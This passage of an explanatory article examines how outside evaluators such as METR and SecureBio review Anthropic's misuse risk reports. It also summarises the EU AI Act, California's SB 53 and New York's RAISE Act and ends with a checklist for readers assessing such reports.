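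SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological misuse. It has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at this level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, so SecureBio has weaker publication rights than METR. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

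In November, METR published its two reports on AI research at Anthropic. McCandlish said the work on research speed began well before the September pledge and was separate from it. The reports show that an evaluator can disagree with Anthropic in public, but they are not evidence that embedded evaluators can check a misuse estimate.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't do what a bank regulator does because it has too few staff, it has close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR has acknowledged such ties. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it also acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affected its work. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

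METR has some financial independence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donations fund it and that it takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies let it use their models for free. Gyges is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement, so METR is not a substitute for a regulator. But METR's public disagreement about the warning threshold gave readers information missing from Anthropic's report.

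The terms of access will vary between companies. CNA says that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that each company chooses its own reviewers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their conclusions less reliable. The statement "independent experts reviewed the model" could mean that they spent a week with a public chatbot or months inside the company.

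### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for safety reports and outside evaluation. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

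California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but misuse generally has to cause very large harm to qualify. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The invoice fraud, at $1.1 million a year, would be far below the dollar threshold.

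SB 53 also requires summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. These cover the developer's internal use of its models, so they would reveal little about customers. The law does not require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

None of these three laws requires a developer to publish how many misuse attempts it caught or estimate how many it missed. Incident reports go to officials, who can investigate but may not release the details. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework and describes its scaling policy as voluntary, so a promise that appears only in the scaling policy may not be enforceable.

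| Arrangement | Status | What it could reveal about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Serious incidents, reported to officials |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Risk assessments and outside evaluations |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | The developer's risk framework, and incidents on a catastrophic scale |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Safety incidents, reported to officials |
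| Anthropic's scaling policy | Company promise | Regular risk reports, with outside review in limited cases |
| Embedded evaluators | Company promise | Findings on methods and incidents, without access to customer data |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Depends on the access each company grants |

### A checklist for readers

- **Path:** Does the assessment name the actor, the harm and the step at which the model helps?
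- **Tests:** Does it give the model version, the safeguards in place, the computing budget and the number of attempts?
- **Counts:** How many users or conversations did the developer search, and what counts as one case? Without this, treat the cases as examples, not as a rate.
- **Detection:** What share of misuse does the developer think it catches, how did it measure that share, and has it changed?
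- **Coverage:** Which customers, staff, contractors or services did nobody monitor?
- **Comparison:** Is the added harm measured against no AI, an older model or the best available substitute?
- **Range:** Would the verdict be the same at both ends?
- **Revision:** What finding would change the verdict, and has the developer moved its threshold since the last report?
- **Outside review:** Who chose the reviewers, what could they not see, and did they need permission to publish?
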